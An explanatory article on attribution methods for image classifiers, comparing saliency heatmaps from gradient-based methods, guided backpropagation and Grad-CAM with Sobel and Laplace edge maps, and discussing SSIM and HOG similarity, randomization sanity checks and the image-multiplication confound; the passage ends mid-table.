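# Saliency maps that resemble edge detectors, and how to tell image structure from model evidence

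## What saliency maps and edge detectors compute

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an array the size of an input image that scores each pixel's importance to a model's output. People use these maps to check what a prediction depends on; a doctor, for instance, may want to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. The procedure that computes the map from the model and the image is called an attribution method. An edge detector also produces an array the size of the image, with high values wherever brightness changes sharply, but it needs only the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps closely resemble edge maps, which raises the question of how much of a heatmap comes from the model and how much from the image.

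### The classifier

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one number per class, called the class score or logit. $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods mostly start from the score and skip the softmax, because a probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using the score when generating images to maximise a class.

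Most networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The resulting array of sums is called a feature map. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number in the map with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. A deep network stacks many of these layers, each working on the feature maps of the layer below, and training adjusts the weights until the network's scores fit the labels of the example images.

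### Attribution methods that start from the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with an easy case. If the score were linear, $S_c(x)=w^\top x+b$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

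Each entry of the plain gradient gives the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the score down to the pixels. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept each pixel's largest absolute value across the three colour channels. They wanted a quick way to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on one class, with no annotation beyond the image labels.

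A signed map shows positive and negative scores separately, usually in two colours, while an absolute-value map shows only their size. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found absolute-value maps clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggested that this is because the sign can depend on the background, since a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one. The sign has a more consistent meaning on MNIST, where the handwritten digits are always white. They also capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few outlying pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. These choices change how a map looks without changing the model.

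Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel:

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiplied the gradient by the input to improve the look of gradient maps. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact, because $w_i x_i$ is what pixel $i$ adds to the total. Take the score $S=3x_1-2x_2$ and an image with $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=0.9$. The gradient is $(3,-2)$, which ranks the first pixel higher by absolute value. The product is $(0.3,-1.8)$, which ranks the second pixel higher because it is brighter.

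Both methods break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network of one variable, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, and multiplying by the input leaves it at 0, even though $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x'$ to the actual image and multiplies by the distance covered:

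$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call the reference a baseline, and it is usually a black image. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals $f(2)-f(0)$. The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the reference, a property they call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network approximate the integral.

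For a linear model, integrated gradients equals $(x-x')\odot w$, which is gradient times input when the reference $x'$ is all zeros. Adebayo and colleagues include an extra factor of one half, which must be a mistake because the attributions would then add up to only half the change in score. A constant factor does not change how a map looks, however. DeepLIFT, a related method proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another related method, distributes the score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input when the activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

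SmoothGrad has a different target, the speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the derivative for a single pixel can swing widely between two images that no person could tell apart. They therefore add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this $n$ times and average:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

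Here $M_c$ is the map from the plain gradient or another gradient-based method. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel value range worked well when the maps were judged by eye, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. A variant, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average.

### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted sharper pictures of the image parts that activate units in the higher layers of a network. Guided backpropagation gets them by altering one rule of the backward pass. Let $a$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up, and $g$ the gradient that arrives at it on the way down. The two procedures pass on

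$$\text{ordinary: } g\cdot\mathbf 1[a>0]\qquad\qquad \text{guided: } g\cdot\mathbf 1[a>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[g>0]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose three units had inputs 2, 2 and −1 and receive gradients 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.5, −0.3 and 0. Guided backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and 0.

The deletions accumulate over the layers. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that, as a result, a pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output on which every ReLU is active and every partial derivative is positive. The map therefore contains many more zeros than the plain gradient. It is also no longer a derivative of anything, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not show how changing a pixel would change the score.

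Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, had another complaint. In a picture with both a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for either class. Grad-CAM aims at a map that singles out the class in question, and it works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

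The weight $\alpha^c_k$ is the average gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions of feature map $k$. The weighted sum shows where the feature maps that raise the class score are active, and the ReLU removes the places where the sum is negative, which probably belong to other classes. In VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, the result is a 14 × 14 grid. It becomes a blurry map when enlarged to the size of the photograph, too coarse to trace an outline. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying this map by the guided backpropagation map, so all of its fine lines come from guided backpropagation.

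### The Sobel and Laplace filters

An edge detector uses the same sliding multiplication as a convolutional layer, with weights that somebody fixed in advance. The Sobel filter has two kernels, one for changes from left to right and one for changes from top to bottom:

$$K_x=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad K_y=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

If $G_x$ and $G_y$ are the two sums at a pixel, the strength of the edge there is $\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2}$. The Laplace filter has a single kernel, which adds up the four direct neighbours of a pixel and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

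$$K_L=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

(Some textbooks print these kernels mirrored or with the signs reversed. The strength of the edges comes out the same.)

Now take a patch of three identical rows, each with the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90: a dark area on the left and a bright one on the right. Centre $K_x$ on the third pixel of the middle row. The kernel then covers three rows of 10, 10, 90. The top row gives −10 + 90 = 80, the middle row gives −20 + 180 = 160, and the bottom row gives 80 again, for a total of 320. $K_y$ gives 0, because the rows do not differ. The Laplace filter at the same pixel gives 10 + 10 + 10 + 90 − 4 × 10 = 80. One pixel further right it gives 90 + 90 + 10 + 90 − 4 × 90 = −80. Across the whole middle row:

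| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Sobel strength | – | 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 | – |
| Laplace | – | 0 | 80 | −80 | 0 | – |

The outermost pixels have no value here because they lack neighbours on one side. Elsewhere, both filters output zero in the flat areas and nonzero values at the step. The Laplace filter's output also changes sign across the step, so the edge appears as two lines of opposite sign in a signed display and as one thick line in absolute values.

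The word "gradient" can mislead because it has two meanings here. The Sobel filter approximates the gradient of the image, which is how brightness changes from one position to the next. The plain gradient used in attribution is how a class score changes as a pixel's brightness changes. Only the score gradient depends on the network, and its formula doesn't require it to be large along contours.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

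Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. A map can have either property without the other. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and look wrong to a person. A careful pencil outline of the boat will look convincing even though it contains no information about the network.

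Early researchers judged heatmaps by plausibility, largely because they had nothing better. Smilkov and colleagues noted that no ground truth existed and judged maps partly by whether they highlighted the object rather than the background. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels of a raw gradient map might describe the network correctly and only look like noise. Their other, stricter criterion was that in an image with two objects, the map for each class should concentrate on the right one. An edge detector cannot meet this criterion because its output is the same for every class.

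A seemingly more objective test is to have people draw a box around each object and measure how much of the attribution falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction. In their example of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. A score based on boxes would penalize the method for those pixels, even if the network did rely on the leaf. More generally, they could not find an empirical test that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they argued from axioms such as completeness instead.

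### Two meanings of "important pixel"

"Important pixels" can mean the pixels that affect the model's output, which we can test by changing pixels and measuring the score. The result depends on the size of the change, because in the flat example above a small change to $x$ leaves the output unchanged, while setting $x$ to zero removes it entirely. The phrase can also mean the pixels that carry information about the label. That depends only on the images and their labels, so it can be studied without a trained model.

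The two answers often differ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) distinguishes cues that are causally tied to a label, such as the body of a car, from cues that merely occur with it, such as a highway in the background. Ordinary training does not stop a network from relying on the highway alone. In such a network, changing the highway pixels changes the output and changing the car body does not, although the car body still carries all the information a person would need to name the object.

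In the founding paper, Simonyan and colleagues move from one meaning to the other within two sentences. They describe the plain gradient as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most, then add that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. The expectation is reasonable, and they had some evidence for it. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw a box around the object, their method reached a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent without any training on object positions (the winner, with such training, reached 29.9). But the method used the heatmap only as a starting point. It built colour models of the foreground and background from the pixels with high and low saliency, and a segmentation algorithm then used the photograph's colours to find the extent of the object, so the boxes depended partly on the image itself. The result suggests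 that pixels with large gradients tend to lie on the object, but it is much weaker evidence about which pixels the network depended on.

### The input-structure confound

In a photograph of a dark bird against a blank sky, a Sobel filter responds along the bird's outline and in its plumage, and gives zero across the sky. The output looks like a drawing of the bird, which is also the object the label names. If an attribution method picks up the contours of its input for some reason unrelated to what the network has learned, its heatmap will show the bird too, and viewers are likely to conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

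That conclusion may be false. Two networks could both classify this image as a bird, one because of the wings and beak, the other because most of its training photographs with an empty blue background showed birds. A heatmap made largely of image contours would look the same for both. This is the input-structure confound. Contours and brightness in the image shape the heatmap and also mark the object, so the heatmap seems to show what the model uses even when it does not.

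How easy the confound is to notice depends on the photograph. Against the blank sky, the only edges are the bird's, so a heatmap that copied the edges would highlight the bird. If the same bird were in a leafless tree, an edge detector would draw every twig, most of them more sharply than the bird, and a heatmap that copied those edges would look wrong at a glance.

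## Comparing a heatmap with an edge map

Adebayo and colleagues show heatmaps beside the output of an edge detector in a single figure. They fed three ImageNet photographs, of a junco (a small bird), corn and a wheaten terrier, to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each photograph has a row of maps from seven attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and gradient times input. The edge detector's output looks strikingly like some of these maps, and it highlights parts of the image that could be mistaken for the reasons behind the classification.

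Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output. Their maps also changed least when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers. The resemblance alone could be a coincidence, but if a map barely changes when the weights do, its detail must come from something other than what the network learned, probably the image.

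Still, three photographs and one network are limited evidence. The agreement between guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM adds little, since all the fine lines in Guided Grad-CAM come from guided backpropagation. Mucsányi and colleagues call both methods "essentially edge detectors" in their textbook, which is a stronger claim than the pictures support. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network, but later experiments found networks for which the guided backpropagation map did change.

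### SSIM and HOG similarity

An enlarged version of the figure gives two similarity scores alongside the maps. One is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two images through a small window that slides across both. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as a score from −1 to 1 that combines average brightness, contrast and structure. For a patch $A$ of one map and the matching patch $B$ of the other, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula as

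$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{k_1+2ab}{k_1+a^2+b^2}\cdot\frac{k_2+2c}{k_2+v_A+v_B}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the averages of the two patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, and $c$ is their covariance, which is positive when the patches are bright in the same places. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. *Novelty Detection* shows what SSIM adds to a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A noisy copy and a brightened copy of the same photograph had almost the same mean squared error, 91.7 and 90.6, but their SSIM values were 0.64 and 0.98, because brightening does not change the structure.

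SSIM is sensitive to position, so it can give a low score to two maps that a person would say show the same line. For example, both maps might contain a vertical line in the same 5 × 5 pixel window, one pixel wide, with value 1 on a background of 0. If the lines coincide, the score is 1. If one line is shifted a single column to the side, both averages are still 0.2 and both variances 0.16, but the covariance is −0.04, so the score falls to −0.08 / 0.32 = −0.25 (ignoring the constants).

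HOG similarity is less sensitive to small shifts. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides an image into cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions within each cell. "Gradient" here means the image gradient, as in the Sobel filter. A line that moves by one pixel usually stays in its cell, so the histogram hardly changes. *Sketch-based Creativity Support Tools using Deep Learning* (2021) uses HOG features to match hand-drawn sketches with edge maps of screenshots, and says they work well partly because they tolerate small shifts and rotations. Adebayo and colleagues used cells of 16 × 16 pixels and took the Pearson correlation between the histograms of the two maps. Their SSIM window was 5 pixels wide.

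To measure a baseline for unrelated images, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with masks of random noise. The average SSIM was 0.00027 and the average HOG similarity was −0.0016. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also scored close to zero against noise, as did pairs of random masks. The largest value was a HOG similarity of 0.078, between two masks of uniform noise. Noise would therefore not produce a score of 0.5 against an edge map.

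But a heatmap can easily score higher than noise, because areas that are blank in both maps raise the SSIM. If a window is blank in both, every average, variance and covariance in the formula is zero, so each factor is a constant divided by itself and the window scores 1. For a bird against a blank sky, 80 per cent of the windows might be blank in both the heatmap and the edge map. The average SSIM would then be 0.8 even if the windows containing the bird scored zero. Random masks have no blank areas, so calibrating against them can't reveal this problem. The edge map of a different photograph with a similarly plain background is a better reference. If the heatmap scores nearly as high against that edge map, the score reflects the blank background.

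SSIM has two further weaknesses, which bias the score in opposite directions. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that edges often score close to 1 even when the error is large all over the image, so SSIM can exaggerate how similar two maps are when both consist mostly of strong lines. Noise lowers the score. Binder and colleagues show that when the covariance is zero, the second factor shrinks to $k_2/(k_2+v_A+v_B)$, which is tiny for any patch with visible detail. They derived this for heatmaps from two versions of a network, but the same algebra applies to a heatmap and an edge map. A speckled gradient map will score low against an edge map because of the speckle, whether or not the gradient describes the network well, so a low score doesn't show that the map is faithful.

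### A photograph reduced to its edges

In a second comparison, Adebayo and colleagues altered the photograph instead of the network. They multiplied it pixel by pixel by the output of an edge detector, which set everything except the edges to zero, and recomputed the heatmaps. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before, so the surfaces and shading between the edges evidently contributed little to them.

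From this they conclude that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image. The figure supports the claim for the two guided methods, on one image and judged by eye. However, Inception v3 may recognise the object by its contours and give nearly the same class score to the version with only edges, in which case a faithful map should look the same too. Repeating the experiment and recording the class score for both images would test this. If the score drops sharply but the map stays the same, the map does not reflect the score. If neither changes much, the result is not evidence against the method.

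### The two randomization tests

In the model parameter randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues replace a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the top layer down or one layer at a time, and measure how much the heatmap changes. In the data randomization test, they train a second network of the same design on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised the labels, then compare its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

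The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Training on shuffled labels had some visible effect on guided backpropagation, but most of the digit still had positive scores in the map of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results because multiplying by the image keeps it visible in the map. The junco was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the ranking by signed value lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers became random.

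Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and for one with completely random weights. This should worry doctors, because someone who checked the map to see whether the trained network relied on the right bones would have found the random network's map just as reassuring.

The 2018 paper reports that the guided maps did not change on any of the architectures and datasets it covers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes the narrower claim that on VGG-16, guided backpropagation and several related methods were insensitive to the weights of the higher layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the test on 200 images for each network and found that the guided map stayed identical when they randomized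 only the last layer. That layer turns the features into class scores, so a method that does not depend on it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

Other networks gave different results. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) tested a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and averaged the maps over many runs in which random units were switched off. The SSIM between the original and randomized guided maps fell to about 0.1, which the paper counts as a pass. But the maps also became noisier as more weights were randomized, and noise alone lowers SSIM. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) examined networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. With guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, only one of the three detectors, EfficientDet-D0, produced maps that passed both tests. Maps for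 another, Faster R-CNN, could contain large checkerboard patterns that persisted as the weights were randomized, so a map's structure can come from the network's architecture as well as from the image.

A published evaluation of a method is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the network in question. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that generated a new mask of random noise for every network would pass both perfectly and explain nothing.

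### A procedure for checking a heatmap

The 2018 comparison is easy to repeat for any heatmap when its image and network are also available. Most of the work is making the heatmap and the edge map comparable.

1. Compute the edge map from the exact image that enters the network, after any cropping and resizing. The Sobel strength is a reasonable default. An edge map of the original file may be a few pixels out of line, and SSIM punishes that heavily.

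2. Match the resolution. If the heatmap began as a 14 × 14 grid, as Grad-CAM's does in VGG-16, average the edge map down to the same grid. Comparing a sharp edge map with an enlarged, blurry heatmap would mainly measure the blur. On so small a grid, use rank correlation, because a HOG cell of 16 × 16 pixels would be larger than the map.

3. Match the normalization. Sobel strengths are never negative, so take absolute values of the heatmap, cap both maps at the same percentile and scale them to the same range. Keep the signed heatmap for the comparison between networks.

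4. Measure the similarity with SSIM and HOG, then repeat the measurement with edge maps of other photographs. The gap between the right photograph and the wrong ones is more informative than the score itself.

5. Build an untrained network of the same architecture, compute its heatmap for the same image and class, and process it in the same way. Compare it with the edge map and with the heatmap of the trained network. Do this for several sets of random weights and a few dozen images.

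An entirely untrained network is a cleaner comparison than one with only its top layers randomized. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained VGG-16 and randomized everything above layer 12. Hats, fish outlines and a golf flagstick still stood out in the resulting maps, while a lake surface and grass remained irrelevant. They argue that a faithful map has to behave this way to some extent, because higher layers can't respond to the lake if the lower layers don't. They also found that randomizing a single layer of ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass layers, left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. When the outputs barely change, a faithful map shouldn't change much either, so it is worth checking the scores before blaming the method.

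Sixt and colleagues found that, for some methods, randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map but left the picture otherwise intact. Ordinary SSIM can be low in such cases even though the structure is the same, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and reported the higher similarity.

### What a resemblance proves

A close match between the heatmap and the edge map is a reason to suspect that the attribution method copied contours from the image, but it does not prove this, because the network may itself rely on contours. If a network tells birds from aeroplanes by their outlines, a faithful heatmap should highlight those outlines and will therefore resemble the output of a Sobel filter.

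The untrained network helps separate image structure from model evidence. If its map shows the same contours as the trained network's, those contours are not evidence of what the network learned in training. The trained network may still depend on them, but this method can't show it. If the contours appear only after training, the case for the heatmap is stronger, though training could also have changed how image structure affects the map. For the bird in the leafless tree, if the map marks the beak but leaves out a sharper twig beside it, edge sharpness alone doesn't explain what the map highlights.

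Guided backpropagation can do well on occlusion tests, which cover the parts of the image that a map scores highest and measure how far the model's output falls. When Binder and colleagues replaced patches with a blurred copy of the photograph, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though it did worse than all three under weight randomization. So a map can look like an edge map, fail the randomization test and still highlight pixels that matter to the output. If a network relies on an object's contours, blurring them will lower its output, so a map that highlights contours regardless of the network will do well on the test. The natural control is to score a plain edge map in the same way.

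In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that guided backpropagation and similar methods recover the input information that a network uses for its decision, and that people are wrong to read the result as a score for each pixel. This would explain why the maps look like the image and why covering the highlighted pixels lowers the network's output. But someone using a heatmap in the ordinary way, to find out whether a network recognised the bird or the sky, needs a map that would look different in the two cases. A map that stays much the same when the network's weights are randomized is unlikely to do that.

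### How much a plausible look is worth

The edge detector also changes what one should conclude from a heatmap that looks right. Imagine 200 heatmaps, of which 100 are faithful and 100 contain nothing but image structure. Say that 90 per cent of the faithful maps look plausible, and 80 per cent of the image-only maps do too, because the edges in a photograph so often belong to the object. These percentages are invented for illustration. There would be 90 + 80 = 170 plausible maps, and 90 of them would be faithful:

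$$P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{plausible})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.8\times0.5}\approx0.53$$

A viewer who starts out 50 per cent confident that a map is faithful should end up about 53 per cent confident, because the change depends on the ratio of the two percentages, 90 to 80, and not on how convincing the map looks. Even if every faithful map looked plausible, the viewer's confidence would rise only to 56 per cent.

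An implausible map would shift the viewer's belief further. Of the 30 implausible maps, 10 are faithful, so the viewer's confidence that the map is faithful would fall to 33 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that faithful maps rarely look wrong. If the network often relies on backgrounds, as with the boats and the water, many faithful maps will look wrong, and the viewer's confidence should fall less.

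Ten plausible heatmaps would raise the belief to about 76 per cent if each were independent evidence. They aren't independent, and so add less, if they all come from one method and from photographs with plain backgrounds, because a method that copies edges will produce a plausible map for every such photograph.

Choosing better photographs helps. With the bird among the twigs, perhaps only 20 per cent of image-only maps would look plausible. If 90 per cent of faithful maps still looked plausible, seeing a plausible map would raise the belief that it is faithful from 50 to about 82 per cent.

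## Methods that multiply by the image

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input image, element by element. Even if the gradient is pure noise, the image can remain recognisable in the result. Several widely used attribution methods also multiply by the input, so image structure can enter their heatmaps through the multiplication alone.

### The image factor in four methods

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote four methods in a common form. Each one multiplies the image, or its difference from a reference image, by a quantity that depends on the network:

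| Method | Image factor | Model factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $x$ | gradient at $x$ |
| Integrated gradients | $x-x'$ | gradient averaged along the line from $x'$ to $x$ |
| ε-LRP | $x$ | gradient with each unit's slope replaced by $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $x-x'$ | gradient with each unit's slope replaced by $\dfrac{f(z)-f(z')}{z-z'}$ |

Here $f$ is a unit's activation function, $z$ is the number that enters the unit, and $z'$ is that number when the network receives the reference image. ε-LRP is the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that adds a small number ε to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

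Under some conditions the methods give identical maps. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so ε-LRP equals gradient times input in a network whose only activation functions are ReLUs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same result by a different derivation. DeepLIFT also gives this map if the reference is all zeros and the network has no bias terms, because every $z'$ is zero and the fraction in the table becomes $f(z)/z$. Integrated gradients gives the same map in such a network. Dimming the image towards zero scales the input of every ReLU by the same factor and switches none of them on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line.

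Most real networks have biases, so the four maps differ. The conditions only determine whether the model factor is the ordinary gradient, and the image factor is present either way. An extreme model factor can still make the image factor hard to see. With a sigmoid, for example, $f(0)=0.5$, so at $z=0.01$ the ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrates its scores on a few pixels and doesn't produce a meaningful map.

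### Random numbers in place of the gradient

To find out how much the image factor contributes, Adebayo and colleagues removed the network. They took an ImageNet photograph $x$, drew two random arrays $u$ and $v$, and compared the products $x\odot u$ and $x\odot v$. They used both uniform and truncated normal random numbers, and increased the noise step by step. The photograph dominated the products even when the random arrays changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this kind could mostly return the input whenever the gradient looks noisy. Smilkov and colleagues describe raw gradient maps as typically noisy.

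A short calculation shows why. Suppose that pixel $i$ has brightness $x_i\ge 0$, and that its gradient $g_i$ is a random number with mean zero, drawn from the same distribution at every pixel. Write $m$ for the average size of the gradient, $E|g_i|$. Then

$$E[x_ig_i]=x_i\,E[g_i]=0,\qquad E|x_ig_i|=x_i\,E|g_i|=m\,x_i$$

The expected signed map is blank. The expected absolute-value map is a dimmed copy of the photograph, and rescaling it for display removes the dimming.

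A viewer's eye blends neighbouring pixels, so even a single map looks much like an average over many random gradients. If the gradients are uniform between −1 and 1, their absolute values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Over a patch of 25 equally bright pixels, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.06. A patch with brightness 0.9 will therefore average about 0.45 ± 0.05 in the map, and a patch with brightness 0.3 about 0.15 ± 0.02, so the two are easy to tell apart.

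The correlation between two such maps can be worked out exactly for a simple image. Let 20 per cent of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest 0, and let $u$ and $v$ be independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$. Then $E|u|=\tfrac12$, $E[u^2]=\tfrac13$, and each absolute-value map has a mean of $0.2\times\tfrac12=0.1$. Across all pixels,

$$\text{covariance}=0.2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12-0.1^2=0.04,\qquad \text{variance}=0.2\times\tfrac13-0.1^2\approx0.0567$$

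and the correlation is $0.04/0.0567\approx0.71$. For the signed maps both means are zero and the covariance is $0.2\times E[u]\times E[v]=0$, so the correlation is 0. Two maps with no model information whatever look much alike in absolute values and have nothing in common once the signs are visible.

The effect is weaker for a photograph with few black pixels. If brightness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the same calculation gives 0.38 instead of 0.71. This fits the remark by Adebayo and colleagues that the image dominates most in sparse inputs such as MNIST digits, where the background is zero.

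Multiplying by the image makes the map reflect the image's brightness rather than its edges. A Sobel filter gives zero inside a large white area, whereas these maps show speckle throughout it. The object's outline is visible because the speckle is stronger on one side of it than on the other.

### Why the junco stayed visible

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3 from the top layer down, in 17 steps, the junco in the input image stayed visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. The maps' absolute values stayed highly correlated with those of the original maps, while the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero.

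The calculation predicts this pattern, provided that the gradients of the trained and randomized networks are unrelated and both are spread fairly evenly over the image. The bird appears in both maps because each map is a gradient multiplied by the same photograph. The signs come from the gradients, which are now unrelated.

Another result from the experiment supports this explanation. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the curves for the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincided on Inception v3. The three methods differed only on the measures that ignore signs, so multiplying by the image affected those measures but not the signed one.

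The same thing happened when the network was trained on MNIST with shuffled labels. Many of the signs in the maps changed, but the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could conceivably mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had only memorised random labels.

### The linear model and the missing factor of two

The simplest model that shows the effect is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x$. Its plain gradient is $w$ for every image. SmoothGrad averages this constant gradient over noisy copies of the image, so it also returns $w$. If the weights are random, both maps are white noise, as they should be. Integrated gradients multiplies the same noise by $x-x'$ and returns a noisy version of the image.

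The stray factor of ½ mentioned earlier enters when Adebayo and colleagues solve this case:

$$(x-x')\odot\int_0^1 w\,\alpha\,d\alpha=(x-x')\odot\frac w2$$

In the earlier example, $S=3x_1-2x_2$ with $x=(0.1,0.9)$, the score of the image is −1.5 and the score of an all-zero reference is 0, so the attributions must add up to −1.5. The attributions without the extra factor, 0.3 and −1.8, add up correctly. The extra factor halves them to 0.15 and −0.9, which add up to −0.75.

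The error probably comes from the notation. The integral in the definition contains $\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)/\partial x$. Reading this as a derivative with respect to the final image $x$ introduces a factor of $\alpha$ through the chain rule, and $\alpha$ integrates to ½. The definition requires the gradient of $f$ at the intermediate point, which is $w$ for a linear model, so the correct factor is 1. The proof by Ancona and colleagues also gives a factor of 1.

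### Black pixels and the reference image

With a black reference, a black pixel has $x_i-x'_i=0$, so its attribution is exactly zero, however strongly the network responds to it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the black image for object recognition because a reference should represent the absence of the input and have a score near zero. But objects can also be black, and Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that any reference can confuse a missing feature with a real one that has the same value. They call zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice.

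Consider again the dark bird against the sky, reduced to two pixels. The bird pixel is black ($x_b=0$), the sky pixel is white ($x_s=1$), and an invented linear network computes $S=-4x_b+x_s$, so it responds mainly to the darkness of the bird. Integrated gradients gives these results:

| Reference | Bird | Sky | Sum |
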